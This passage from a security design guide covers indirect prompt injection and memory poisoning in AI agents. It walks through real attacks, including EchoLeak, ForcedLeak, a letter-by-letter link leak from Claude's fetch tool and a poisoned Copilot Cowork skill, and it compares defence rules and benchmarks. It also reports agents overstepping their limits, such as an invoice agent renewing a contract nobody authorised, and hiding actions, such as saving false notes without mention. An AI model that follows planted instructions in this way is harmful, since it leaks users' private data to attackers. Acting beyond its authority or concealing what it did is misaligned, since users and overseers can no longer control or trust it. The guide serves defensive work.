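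Expiry limits how long an undiscovered note can do harm. The period should run from the user's last confirmation of the note, not its last use, because otherwise the false notes that the assistant relied on most would last longest. Users will have to reconfirm genuine preferences, and expiry doesn't stop a note from causing harm before the period ends. A single check when the note is written can't replace expiry. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher who examined 2,614 simulated attack runs reports that some attacks looked like normal behaviour until a later interaction.

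Separate stores for each user keep one person's poisoned note out of everyone else's sessions, but colleagues can't benefit from what others have taught the system. Notes can also be separated by task, so that the mail assistant reads its notes on tone when it drafts a reply but not when it chooses a recipient. Instruction files and settings should be read-only for the agent, and the user or developer should change them through another program. The drawback is that the agent can't improve its own procedures without help.

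When a false note is deleted, any summaries, task notes and skills based on it must be deleted too, or the system may copy the false information from one of them back into memory. This requires a record of the sources used for each item. Deleting a summary may also remove genuine information, but the system can rebuild the summary from its other sources if it has kept them.

### A false preferred address in the mail assistant

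Suppose an attacker sends an email that looks like a routine contact update. It says the user now prefers to receive signed contracts at a private address, which belongs to the attacker. During a scheduled inbox check the next morning, the assistant saves the preference without its source and leaves it out of the summary. Two weeks later, the user asks the assistant to send a signed lease to "my preferred address". The new session loads the saved note, and the assistant sends the lease to the attacker. The attacker's instruction reaches this session through the note, so a filter on incoming email doesn't check it.

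With the controls in place, the software blocks the write at seven because the assistant has just read outside email. Instead, it puts a proposal on the settings page that shows the new address, the sender and a link to the original message. The user doesn't recognise the address and rejects the proposal.

The user might also approve the note by mistake. The note still keeps its label, because approval doesn't change where the address came from. When the assistant tries to send the lease, the software finds that the recipient's address came from an outside email and that the user has never entered it themselves. It holds the message and shows the user the full address and its origin.

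Once the user recognises the fraud and deletes the note, the software uses the record of derived notes to find a weekly summary and a task note on sending contracts that both repeat the address. It deletes the task note and rebuilds the summary without the stranger's email. If a six-month expiry had been the only control, the lease would have gone out more than five months before the note expired.

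## List the actions that can leak data or change something

The false note in the lease example did no harm until the assistant sent a message. Once designers know what the system reads and stores, they need to list what it can do, including anything ordinary software does automatically with the model's output. Some actions send data out of the system, and any means of doing so is called an exit channel. Others change something, such as a bank balance, a file or the list of people who can open a folder. A single action can do both. For example, the mail assistant could send an email that leaks a contract to a stranger and commits to the stranger's price.

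Microsoft similarly separates data leaks from harmful changes in its July 2025 account of its defences against indirect prompt injection. It notes that leaks are a risk in many kinds of application, while the risk of harmful changes depends on what the product can do. A feature that only answers questions may be unable to change anything but still leak data through the window that displays its answers.

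### How reading and displaying send data

A program loads a web page or an image by sending a request to the server named in the address. The part of the address after the server's name can hold almost any text, and whoever runs the server can record it. If the model writes an image address that ends with a line from the user's email, loading the image sends that line to the server's owner. The server can return an ordinary picture, so the user notices nothing.

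A chat window in a browser usually loads images as soon as it displays an answer. A link can also carry data, but sends it only when the user clicks it or a program fetches a preview. Microsoft also lists tools that publish text, for example in a public code repository, and covert channels, in which the attacker learns something by observing whether the agent called a tool.

Search tools belong on the list too. Willison describes a September 2025 demonstration of an attack on the agent in Notion, a workplace note-taking product. Hidden text in a PDF led the agent to put client names and revenue figures into a web address and pass that address to its search tool, which accepted addresses as well as search terms. Willison suggested that Notion stop the search tool from accepting addresses.

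For each exit channel, the designer should record which program sends the request, who runs the server that receives it, and how much of the request the model can choose. An attacker can do very little with a tool that fetches one fixed address, but can use a tool that fetches any address the model writes to send out anything in the context.

### Approved addresses that an attacker can use

Many products restrict exit channels with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. The EchoLeak attack (CVE-2025-32711) got past one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. The attack began with an email from outside the company. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that researchers at Aim Labs wrote a long email covering many office topics, so that Copilot would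 retrieve part of it for many different questions. Microsoft's filter for planted commands missed the email because its instructions appeared to address the employee.

When the employee later asked about one of those topics, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The planted text led Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into an image address. Copilot normally removed outside links and images from its answers, but it missed those written in a less common format. The browser was also set to load images only from an allowlist, but that list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the data to the attacker's server without the employee having to click anything.

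Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the discovery to January 2025, Microsoft's fix on its own servers to May and the public disclosure to 11 June. It says Microsoft began removing the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Aim Labs' two accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability* mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. That setting may be one of the options Microsoft added, which would explain the conflict.

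Designers who find a relay like the Teams service on their allowlist should remove it or limit what it will fetch, because blocking one way of writing a link leaves the relay available to anyone who finds another way.

The ForcedLeak attack, described earlier, entered Salesforce's Agentforce through a public web form and sent data out through the address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from domains on an allowlist, but one of those domains had expired and Salesforce no longer owned it. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), the domain was available for as little as $5. Researchers at Noma Security registered it, and Agentforce then sent customer data to a server that Salesforce's settings approved.

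Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce deployed its fix on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce recovered the domain. It also made the services behind Agentforce check addresses against a list of trusted URLs before an answer reaches the user's browser, but someone still has to keep that list accurate.

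A domain can also be a bad choice from the start. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* says this newer product removes addresses from answers unless the customer has listed them, and gives Google Docs as an example to add. Anyone can create a Google document, so a customer should check whether an outsider could receive data through that address. PromptArmor, which monitors the security of AI products, advises against broad address patterns that cover sites hosting other people's content, and recommends blocking images unless the product needs them (*One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk*).

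An agent can leak data through an allowed domain, even one that belongs to its vendor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only domains on an allowlist, which included Anthropic's API. PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that planted text could make the agent upload the user's files through that API to the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a similar way to get data out of Claude's Code Interpreter. The default allowlist in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests.

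A review of an allowlist should check who owns each domain and when its registration expires. It should also check whether an outsider can open an account there, read its request logs or make it fetch another address. These answers can change even if the agent doesn't, so each review should set a date for the next one.

### Links written by the attacker

Anthropic tried to prevent leaks from Claude's web-fetch tool by limiting where addresses could come from. Claude could open an address that the user had typed or the search tool had returned, but not one it had composed itself. A planted command to add the user's answers to an address and visit it would fail even if Claude tried to follow it. Willison (2026) had admired this design, but reported on 15 July that Ayush Paul had found a gap in it.

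The tool would also open links inside pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site that showed planted text only to visitors identifying themselves as Claude. According to the text, an AI assistant had to identify its user by following links letter by letter. Claude had details about the user from past conversations, and as it opened the links, the server's log recorded letters that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The attacker had written every address Claude opened, so nothing in the requests looked like private data.

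Choosing one of n links on a page can leak at most log₂ n bits. The blogger dyb counts 27 links on each of Paul's pages, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each fetch can leak at most log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. The blogger estimates that the whole attack needed about 30 fetches.

Across k fetches from pages with n links each, the leak is at most k × log₂ n bits, so capping the number of fetches reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. Ten fetches from pages with 27 links can reveal ten letters. With 1,000 links per page, ten fetches could leak about 100 bits, enough for roughly 21 letters.

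Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, had listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses and warned of "residual risk". It suggested capping the number of fetches, allowing only known domains or switching the tool off. After Paul's report, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links found inside fetched pages, so Claude can no longer use it to work through a site by following its links. Anthropic paid him no reward, saying it had already found the problem itself.

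### Messages to the user and unsafe combinations

Designers may treat an action as harmless because its result reaches only the user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a person's Microsoft 365 account, normally asked for approval before sending an email or posting in Teams, but not when the recipient was the user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison covered in May 2026, shows how an attacker could exploit this exception.

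In the demonstration, a user uploaded a skill file they had found online. Five of its 81 lines were planted instructions. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork loaded the skill and collected download links for the user's recent files. The links included permission to download, so anyone who had one could get the file. Cowork put the links into the addresses of outside images and sent the user a Teams message with those images. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the download links to the attacker's server.

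The attack worked from start to finish in all five trials, but that is too few to estimate a success rate, and the attacker needed the user to install the skill. The user could not have caught the attack by checking the agent's activity log, because the log did not show the message's contents.

PromptArmor describes this as a risk in the product's design and suggests a workaround for administrators: blocking file downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. People can then view affected files only in a browser and cannot print them, sync them or open them in Word or Excel. Designers of similar features could instead have software remove external images from every message the agent sends, including messages to its own user.

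An attacker can combine functions that look reasonable when reviewed separately, such as reading files, messaging the user and displaying images. ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, needed only Gmail access and web browsing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an email with hidden instructions that led the agent to find sensitive messages in Gmail and then open a web address containing what it had found. The agent needed Gmail access to reach the inbox and browsing to send the data out through the web, so removing either function would have blocked this route. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

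The inventory should include combinations of tools, starting with each pairing of a tool that can read private data and a tool or display that can send a request. Ten tools make 45 pairs, not counting longer chains. The list also needs updating when a supplier adds a function to a tool, because a connector that could only read records may be able to send them after an update.

### Actions that change something

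For actions that change something, the designer needs to know how far the change can go before someone else has to approve it, and what it would take to reverse it.

A payment limit answers only part of that question. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and amount may be within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract. The agent misjudges its task without any attacker, and a planted message could push it to do the same. Limits also need to cover the total, because a limit of £500 per payment still allows ten payments totalling £5,000.

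People who trust the user tend to trust messages sent in the user's name. Microsoft points out that a fraudulent link sent this way passes the usual checks for forged email because the message came from the user's account. The user can send a correction, but some recipients may already have acted on the message.

A coding agent that can merge changes into a project's main version is riskier than one that can only propose them for someone else to approve. OpenAI gives the example of text in a code repository that instructs an agent to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. If the agent can only propose changes, this wastes a reviewer's time. But if it can merge them, and the company releases merged code automatically, the harmful code reaches customers. Reversing the merge later doesn't recover data the code has already stolen.

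Running commands deserves its own entry in the inventory because a command can do almost anything the user's account allows. Describing a tool that runs commands as "run tests" understates what it can do. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger, starting with a request to summarise a web page, got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80 percent of his attempts. Anthropic told him that the agent was working as designed.

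Permission changes, such as sharing a folder with an outsider or adding a rule that forwards incoming mail, can keep causing harm after the session ends. Even a change to a customer's contact details can let someone else into the account if the company sends password-reset codes to the new address. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company began requiring confirmation in August 2025 before its agents updated customer contacts, reset passwords or cancelled orders, because of the risk of prompt injection.

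The harm from deletion depends on whether copies survive. Moving a file to a bin that keeps it for 30 days is usually easy to reverse, but permanent deletion may not be. A designer should also check whether the agent's login can delete the backups, since they offer little protection if it can.

### Evidence of real damage

Evidence that these attacks work is much stronger than public evidence of serious losses. The leaks described above were researchers' demonstrations, and Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection. On 8 August 2026, he still described a disaster involving coding agents as a prediction and hoped the year would end without one.

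The 2025 attack on Amazon's coding assistant Q, mentioned earlier, went beyond research because someone put hostile instructions in a real product. This is good evidence that someone tried to cause damage, but it doesn't show that any customer lost data. A smaller but better documented loss occurred in January 2024, when the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers found that it would swear on command. The customers typed the commands themselves, so this was direct prompt injection, and the harm was mainly embarrassment and a withdrawn service.

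These accounts do not establish that prompt injection has caused a large loss, but they do not rule one out, because a victim might never notice. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that checked only the records kept by the user's browser and its own security software could miss the leak. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer.

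### Measuring reach and effect

Past losses are a poor guide, so a designer has to rank actions by what they could do. OpenAI's August 2026 guide offers three measures. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after controls take effect. The maximum completed effect is the worst result the system can cause before another independent decision is required.

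The mail assistant's reachable surface includes the whole mailbox, the user's address, the web and the memory file. It also depends on what the assistant's login permits. If the login allows deleting mail, a flaw in the mail tool could make deletion possible even if the developer gave the model no function for it. As first proposed, the assistant has almost no controls outside the model, so its effective blast radius is nearly as wide as its reachable surface.

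At worst, an email assistant could send the contents of the user's mailbox to an attacker. The harm can extend well beyond email, because many websites send login and password-reset codes to the user's inbox. An attacker could request a code from one of those sites and have the assistant forward it.

OpenAI's measures have no numerical scale, so two reviewers may rank the same action differently. The guide suggests asking which results would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect. The following order comes from asking those questions about each of the mail assistant's actions.

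| Action, most serious first | Worst result before another independent decision | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reply to any address | An attacker receives contracts, bank statements or login codes | No |
| Send a message to the user's contacts | Colleagues receive a convincing fraud from the user's own address | Only in part, with a correction that may arrive too late |
| Open a web address the model wrote | The server's owner receives private text from the context | No |
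| Display outside images and links | The same text leaves when the screen loads an image or the user clicks | No |
| Search the web | The search company receives private text in a query | No |
| Save a note | A later session relies on a false address or preference | Yes, if the user finds the note before the assistant acts on it |
| Display a plain-text summary | The user reads a false account of an email | Usually, by reading the original |

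The third and fourth rows rank below email mainly because a web address holds less text than a message with attachments. But an email that leaks data usually leaves a copy in the sent folder, while an image that does so may leave nothing the user would notice. A reviewer who cares most about detection could reasonably rank those two rows above fraudulent messages to contacts. The search row would also move up if the tool accepted web addresses, as Notion's did.

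The assistant has no tool for making payments, but the action in the second row can still lead to one. The assistant could send a false invoice from the user's address, and a colleague could pay it. The designer should record both the message and the payment, since relying on the colleague to catch the fraud offers little protection when the request seems to come from someone they trust.

Adding controls changes the order. Suppose the software holds every outgoing message until the user approves it. An attack on either of the first two rows can then produce only a draft, and the most serious thing the assistant can do without approval is send private text to a web server. OpenAI makes this point about an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. Approving the final message doesn't undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or stop the agent from disclosing it by another route.

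## Decide which boundaries are high-risk by default

Even a small agent has more paths from outside text to action than a team can test before building it. The mail assistant's inventory lists ten kinds of text and seven actions, which makes 70 pairs. Designers therefore need a rule that marks some of these pairs as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. Three short rules appeared in 2025. They target different harms and give different answers for several versions of the mail assistant.

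### Three rules and the harms they target

Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to steal data. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct it what data to collect and where to send it. Removing any one ability prevents this, and vendors who fixed such flaws usually blocked the external communication. The test applies to the agent as a whole, however few tools it has. GitHub's official MCP server provided all three abilities by itself, because it could read problem reports that anyone may file on a public project, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing what it had read.

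An agent can also do serious damage without leaking anything, for instance by deleting files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both kinds of harm. Until researchers can make agents reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
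- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the designer must provide another reliable way to validate them. Meta aims the rule at the most damaging results of prompt injection and does not cover lesser ones, such as misinformation in an answer.

Meta modeled the rule on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Since 2019, Chromium's developers have avoided combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same code (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*). According to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, Chrome's security team generally won't approve a feature that involves all three. A browser developer can often comply by writing the code in a safer language without users noticing, but an agent's designer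 has no equivalent option and usually has to give up something the user wanted.

David C quotes a third rule, from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this privilege-drop rule, when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule addresses the confused deputy problem, in which someone uses the model to do what they could not do directly. If the context contains text from several parties, the natural reading is that the model keeps only the privileges they all share. If P₀ is the user's privileges and P₁ to Pₙ are the other parties' privileges, the model may use P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ. A single email from a stranger therefore reduces the model's privileges to what a stranger may do with the mailbox, which is to send it a message.

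### The mail assistant under each rule

The table applies the rules to the assistant as first proposed and to four other versions.

| Version | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege-drop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail, searches the web, saves notes and sends replies without asking | All three abilities present | A, B and C: needs supervision | Breaks the rule, since a stranger can't send mail as the user |
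| Only summarises the inbox, in plain text | No external communication, so no warning | A and B: acceptable | Acceptable only if the model reads each message without access to the others |
| Summarises the inbox and deletes junk mail | No external communication, so no warning | A, B and C: needs supervision | Breaks the rule, since a stranger can't delete the user's mail |
| Drafts replies that the user must approve | All three abilities still present | Acceptable, because the user supervises | Acceptable if the user's approval is what releases the message |
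| Edits a public page of room bookings, with no access to the mailbox | No private data, so no warning | A and C: depends on what counts as a sensitive system | Acceptable only for changes the sender could make directly |

The rules agree on the first version but on little else. Deletion is the clearest example of what the trifecta misses. A stranger's email could lead the assistant to delete a client's contract, and a designer who checked only for the trifecta would see no problem because no data leaves the mailbox.

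The plain-text summariser shows how strict the privilege-drop rule is. A stranger has no right to read the user's other mail, so a model that has opened a stranger's message should not then open another. A designer can comply by giving each message to a separate model call with no tools and letting ordinary software list the summaries. This separation also limits a planted email to distorting its own summary, which the other two rules don't require. In a shared context, the email could also make the assistant leave out a warning from the user's bank.

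The Rule of Two is most lenient about approval. Meta describes a hypothetical Email-Bot, much like the mail assistant, and accepts a version that reads both strangers' mail and private mail, provided it sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta also warns that a user may confirm a request blindly. The trifecta has no exception for approval, so a designer who counts abilities will still treat the version that drafts mail for approval as exposed.

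### Harm without private data

The booking page is the hardest case for the Rule of Two. Suppose an office uses the assistant, under a separate login, to manage a public page of meeting rooms. The assistant reads requests from anyone and edits the page, which lists only rooms and times. An attacker who neither has nor obtains any private information sends one email that leads it to cancel every booking for the next month. The groups that relied on those bookings lose their rooms.

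Meta's original diagram labelled every overlap of two properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) at first welcomed the rule because it covers state changes, which his trifecta omits. He then objected that untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can do harm even when the agent has no access to private systems or sensitive data. He saw no easy fix, because an exception for that pair would spoil the simplicity of choosing two out of three.

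Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta who had shared the post, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not its data is private. An agent without B may write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection for the booking page because the page matters to the office. The agent therefore has B as well as A and C, and someone must supervise it. But this means the three properties aren't independent. An agent that can change something important always has both B and C, so it has all three once it reads a stranger's text. A designer who decides whether B applies by asking only whether the data is confidential will get the wrong answer. It is safer to identify the maximum completed effect,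 which is the worst result the agent can cause before another independent decision, and to count B as present if that result is serious.

Ayzenberg's definition also concerns harm to the agent's user. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant with A and C that fills in forms and sends requests to any web address. Even if its browser isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts, a planted command could make it submit false reports to other people's websites. Meta lists spam among the threats its rule doesn't cover, so designers need to consider harm to outsiders separately.

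### Changing configuration within a session

An agent can move from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C, browsing the internet without access to internal systems. It then gains access to those systems (B) through a one-way switch that disables communication while it uses them. Meta omits the details for brevity but tells designers to ensure that an attack can't complete the path from A to B to C.

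The web pages stay in the context after the switch, so the agent still has A and must lose all of C. Disabling communication removes only part of C. If the agent could still write to the internal system, it might follow a command planted in those pages to delete records there.

For example, the user might ask the mail assistant to look up an airline's refund rules and compare them with a booking in the inbox. Software first lets the assistant browse, with no access to mail or notes. When the assistant asks for the mailbox, software grants read-only access and, for the rest of the session, turns off:

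- web searches and page fetching
- sending and deleting mail
- writing to memory
- remote images and clickable links in the answer
- any other tool that passes data to an outside company.

The model must not be able to turn any of these back on. They have to stay off until the session ends, because private mail is now in the same context as the web pages. A new session can restore them only if it starts without a summary or note from the old one, since planted text can survive in either. If the user wants to send the result, they can copy it into an email themselves.

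OpenAI's Atlas browser has a simpler option, logged-out mode, where the agent browses without the user's credentials and so has much less of property B. Willison praised this mode in October 2025 but objected that logged-in mode leaves users to judge which sites are safe. He also tried "watch mode", which is meant to pause the agent when the user looks away from a sensitive site. On both GitHub and an online banking site, the agent appeared to carry on after he switched to another application. Designers who rely on supervision to justify giving an agent all three properties should check that the supervision actually happens.

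### The case against fixed boundaries

People often want an agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote, such as the oven temperature in a recipe, the steps in a repair guide, or a website's directions for entering a verification code. A boundary that stops outside text from influencing any action also prevents the agent from doing these tasks.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore define indirect prompt injection by its context. An outside instruction to bake at 350°F is harmless when the user has asked for help with the recipe, while an instruction to email the user's data is an attack. Under their definition, an indirect injection takes place at step t when both of these conditions hold for a source s of the instruction that the agent followed:

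s ∉ S_auth,t and Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 0

S_auth,t is the set of authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user. The function Hₐ takes the agent's action aₜ, the record of earlier steps Trₜ₋₁ and the user's task o₀, and equals 1 if the action serves the task and 0 otherwise. An attack requires both an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the task. The oven temperature meets only the first condition, so it isn't an attack.

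No working tool computes these values reliably. To do so, it would have to determine which text caused the action, where that text came from and whether the action served the task. Siu and colleagues call the functions that supply these answers oracles and present them as ideals that real defences can only approximate. A real defence has to infer the answers from the workings of a neural network, so it may fail on exactly the text an attacker has prepared.

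An example from Siu and colleagues also shows that "serves the task" is too loose a test. A user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page tells it to use a particular payment card. They treat this as a security violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet buying ingredients serves the task, so Hₐ equals 1 and the definition above doesn't count the card instruction as an injection. Their formula for a secure action has the same gap, because it allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. Only their separate check on data flows might catch it. The false-data attacks described earlier exploit this kind of gap by having the agent carry out the right task with the wrong address. Designers who adopt a contextual test should add a fixed rule that outside text can't choose recipients, accounts or permissions.

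In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) built a system to make the contextual judgement while the agent runs. It starts by trusting only the user's request. After each tool call, a small language model splits the result into passages and labels each one as related or unrelated to the task, given everything trusted so far. Software adds the related passages to the trusted set, which guides the agent's next action. A verification code can therefore become trusted halfway through a task. The labels are based on relevance rather than malice, so the system should exclude harmless advertisements along with planted commands.

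The main test used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, daily life and software projects. Many of its tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from external data. The table gives the results, in percent, for agents running on GPT-4o.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
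| None | 37.80 | 55.52 | 53.33 |
| CaMeL, with policies based on the user's request | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PIGuard, a filter for planted commands | 1.67 | 1.46 | 10.00 |
| AuthGraph, which compares data sources with what the user authorised | 2.00 | 47.00 | 51.00 |
| ATrust | 4.37 | 61.13 | 63.33 |

On AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. It completed about a third on AgentDojo, an older benchmark with more conventional tasks, so the zero reflects how much AgentDyn depends on outside instructions. CaMeL's result supports the complaint about fixed boundaries. But Zhang and Lu also class AuthGraph as a fixed boundary, and it let through fewer attacks than ATrust while completing nearly as many tasks as the undefended agent when there was no attack. Some of the loss in completed tasks therefore comes from how a particular system draws its boundary.

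With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, ATrust reduced the attack success rate from 50.19 to 3.61 percent. When the researchers tried adaptive attacks on this version, automatically reworded attacks succeeded in 8.26 percent of cases. Adding one sentence that claimed the outside sources were trustworthy and useful raised the rate to 12.11 percent, more than three times the original 3.61 percent. Writing that sentence took no special skill, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more often.

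Zhang and Lu's figures also depend on the assumption that the user, the tools and the companies providing them are all honest, which excludes poisoned tool descriptions and malicious MCP servers. They trained the labelling model on 1,030 examples and acknowledge that these can't cover the range of real tasks. The results depend heavily on the choice of model, since 35.06 percent of attacks succeeded when they replaced their labelling model with the much larger Qwen3-Coder, without the special training. Because the labels concern relevance, a forged bill could be labelled as related to the task, just as a genuine one would be.

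ATrust looks useful for deciding which outside text an agent may work from. Its results don't justify letting that text trigger a payment or an email with attachments, because one attack in 25 succeeds, which is far too many for actions nobody can reverse. Developers can set fixed limits on such actions and still use a flexible filter on what the agent reads.

### A default-risk decision table

The following table combines the three rules and the contextual definition. No single source proposes it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A designer applies it once to each path from an entry point to a prompt, memory or an action.

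| Question | Answer that raises the risk | Answer that lowers it | Evidence for the lower answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write the text? | Anyone outside the user's and developer's control | Only the user or developer | Logs that trace every passage in the context to its author, including quotations |
| Does the text persist? | A later session can load it, or something based on it | It disappears when the session ends | A harmless test phrase that doesn't reappear in any later session's context |
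| What can it reach? | Private data and an exit channel, or a change to a system that matters | Only plain text on the user's screen | The login's actual permissions, and a failed attempt at each forbidden action |
| Can the user undo the effect? | No, or only after it has done harm | Yes, before anyone relies on it | A timed recovery from a deliberate mistake |
| Does an independent control intervene? | No, or the only check is a model reading the same text | Yes, before the effect | A test in which the control refuses the worst request the model could make |

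A boundary is high-risk by default if all four of these conditions hold: an outsider can write the text, the text can affect something serious, the user can't undo the effect in time, and no independent control intervenes. A condition counts as met if nobody knows whether it holds, since an unknown author or an untested backup is no protection.

Persistence affects the answers to the other questions. If text can last beyond the session, its reach includes everything any later session can do. The user can undo the effect only if they can find and remove every copy before a later session uses it.

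A tester can check the control in the last row by replacing the model with a short script that directly requests the worst action, such as sending a contract to an unknown address. The control passes if it blocks the request.

A low attack success rate shouldn't remove a boundary from the high-risk list, because it covers only the attacks somebody tried. Adding a single sentence tripled the rate for ATrust. The rate can still help a team estimate the risk that remains once controls are in place.

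In the mail assistant as first proposed, the path from a stranger's email to a sent reply is high-risk on every count except persistence, which the attacker doesn't need. The path from the same email to a plain-text summary is lower-risk because the user can compare the summary with the original. The risk rises if people act on summaries without checking them. For example, if a finance team pays invoices from the assistant's summary, text in an outside email can affect what the team pays.

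### Why notes from outside text start as high-risk

A rule that counts properties within one session makes it easy to misjudge the risk from memory. In the lease example, one session read the attacker's email and saved a note, and a later session loaded the note and sent a private file without any new outside text. A designer could count no more than two of Meta's properties in each session, even though the two sessions together let the attacker's email cause a private file to be sent.

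Whether the first session breaks the rule depends on what "change state" means. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an annotated copy of Meta's post on the mbgsec blog, includes a question about whether the phrase covers the agent's internal state, which Meta's post leaves unclear. The safer reading is that saving a note changes state, and that a note derived from outside text is still an untrustworthy input when a later session loads it. On that reading, the second session has all three properties.

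The decision table gives the same result. An outsider can influence the note, it lasts, and its reach grows whenever the developer adds a tool. In principle the user can delete it, but the MemGhost experiments described earlier showed that an agent may save a false note without mentioning it. Ordinary tests are also likely to miss the problem because, as Siu and colleagues point out, benchmarks usually reset the agent's context between tasks, which hides any harm that carries over between sessions. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, makes tracking the origin of memories and isolating them one of its four requirements for safe deployment.

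The drawback of this default is that many harmless notes need a control. A designer can lower the rating for a kind of note by limiting what it can affect. For example, if software supplies notes on writing style only to a model that drafts text, and a separate control prevents that model from choosing recipients or opening files, a false note can do little more than produce an odd draft. A note containing an address, an account number or a permission should keep the high rating unless another control checks that detail when the assistant uses it.

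### One rating too lax and one too strict

One of Meta's versions of Email-Bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, which removes A and lets the agent send messages freely. Rating all mail from the user's saved contacts as trusted would be too lax, because a contact can forward a stranger's message and a thief can take over a contact's account. In either case, an outsider's text reaches a session that can send private files without approval.

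A simple test would reveal the forwarding problem. A tester sends an invented word from an unknown account to one of the contacts, who forwards the message to the user. If the word appears in the logged context of a session that can send mail freely, that session contains text from an untrusted author. The test wouldn't detect a stolen account, so the designer would also need to limit sending. Once the feature is in use, failed tool calls may give an early warning. David C recommends logging them because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

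Zhang and Lu describe a case in which a boundary was too strict. A user with $1,810 in an account asked an agent to transfer everything to Alice except the money needed for an electricity bill. The bill was $156.90, so the correct transfer was $1,653.10. The electricity company's web page contained both the form for retrieving the bill and a planted command. PIGuard detected the command and withheld the whole page. The agent then assumed the bill was $100 and sent Alice $1,710, which left the user $56.90 short.

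A team that measured only blocked attacks would have recorded this as a success. The team could find the error by running ordinary tasks with the filter on and checking the final balances, or by searching the logs for payments made after the filter withheld a page. Software could also stop any payment whose amount doesn't come from a retrieved bill or from the user. The designer could then rate the page's fields separately, so that the page can supply the bill's amount but only the user can supply the receiving account.

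## Redesign the feature so that outside text cannot trigger serious harm

Every path on the high-risk list needs a control that still works after an attacker has fooled the model. A few lines of ordinary code can often provide one, so designers should try simple changes before adopting a new architecture.

### Start with the cheapest changes

The quickest fix is usually to remove a channel through which data can leave. If software strips images and link addresses from the mail assistant's answers before displaying them, attackers can no longer use the routes that EchoLeak and ForcedLeak used, whatever the model writes. The user then has to open the original email to follow a link.

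Narrowing a permission can be just as easy. The mail assistant has no function for deleting mail, so its login shouldn't permit deletion. It shouldn't permit changes to forwarding rules either. Read access can be narrowed too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a booking assistant that looks for free slots in a calendar. If its calendar tool returns event times without descriptions, text that a stranger put in an invitation's description never reaches the model, but the assistant can no longer say what a meeting is about.

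The designer can also put web searches and mail in separate sessions. The session that reads a web page with a planted command then has no private mail to send, provided no summary or note passes between the sessions.

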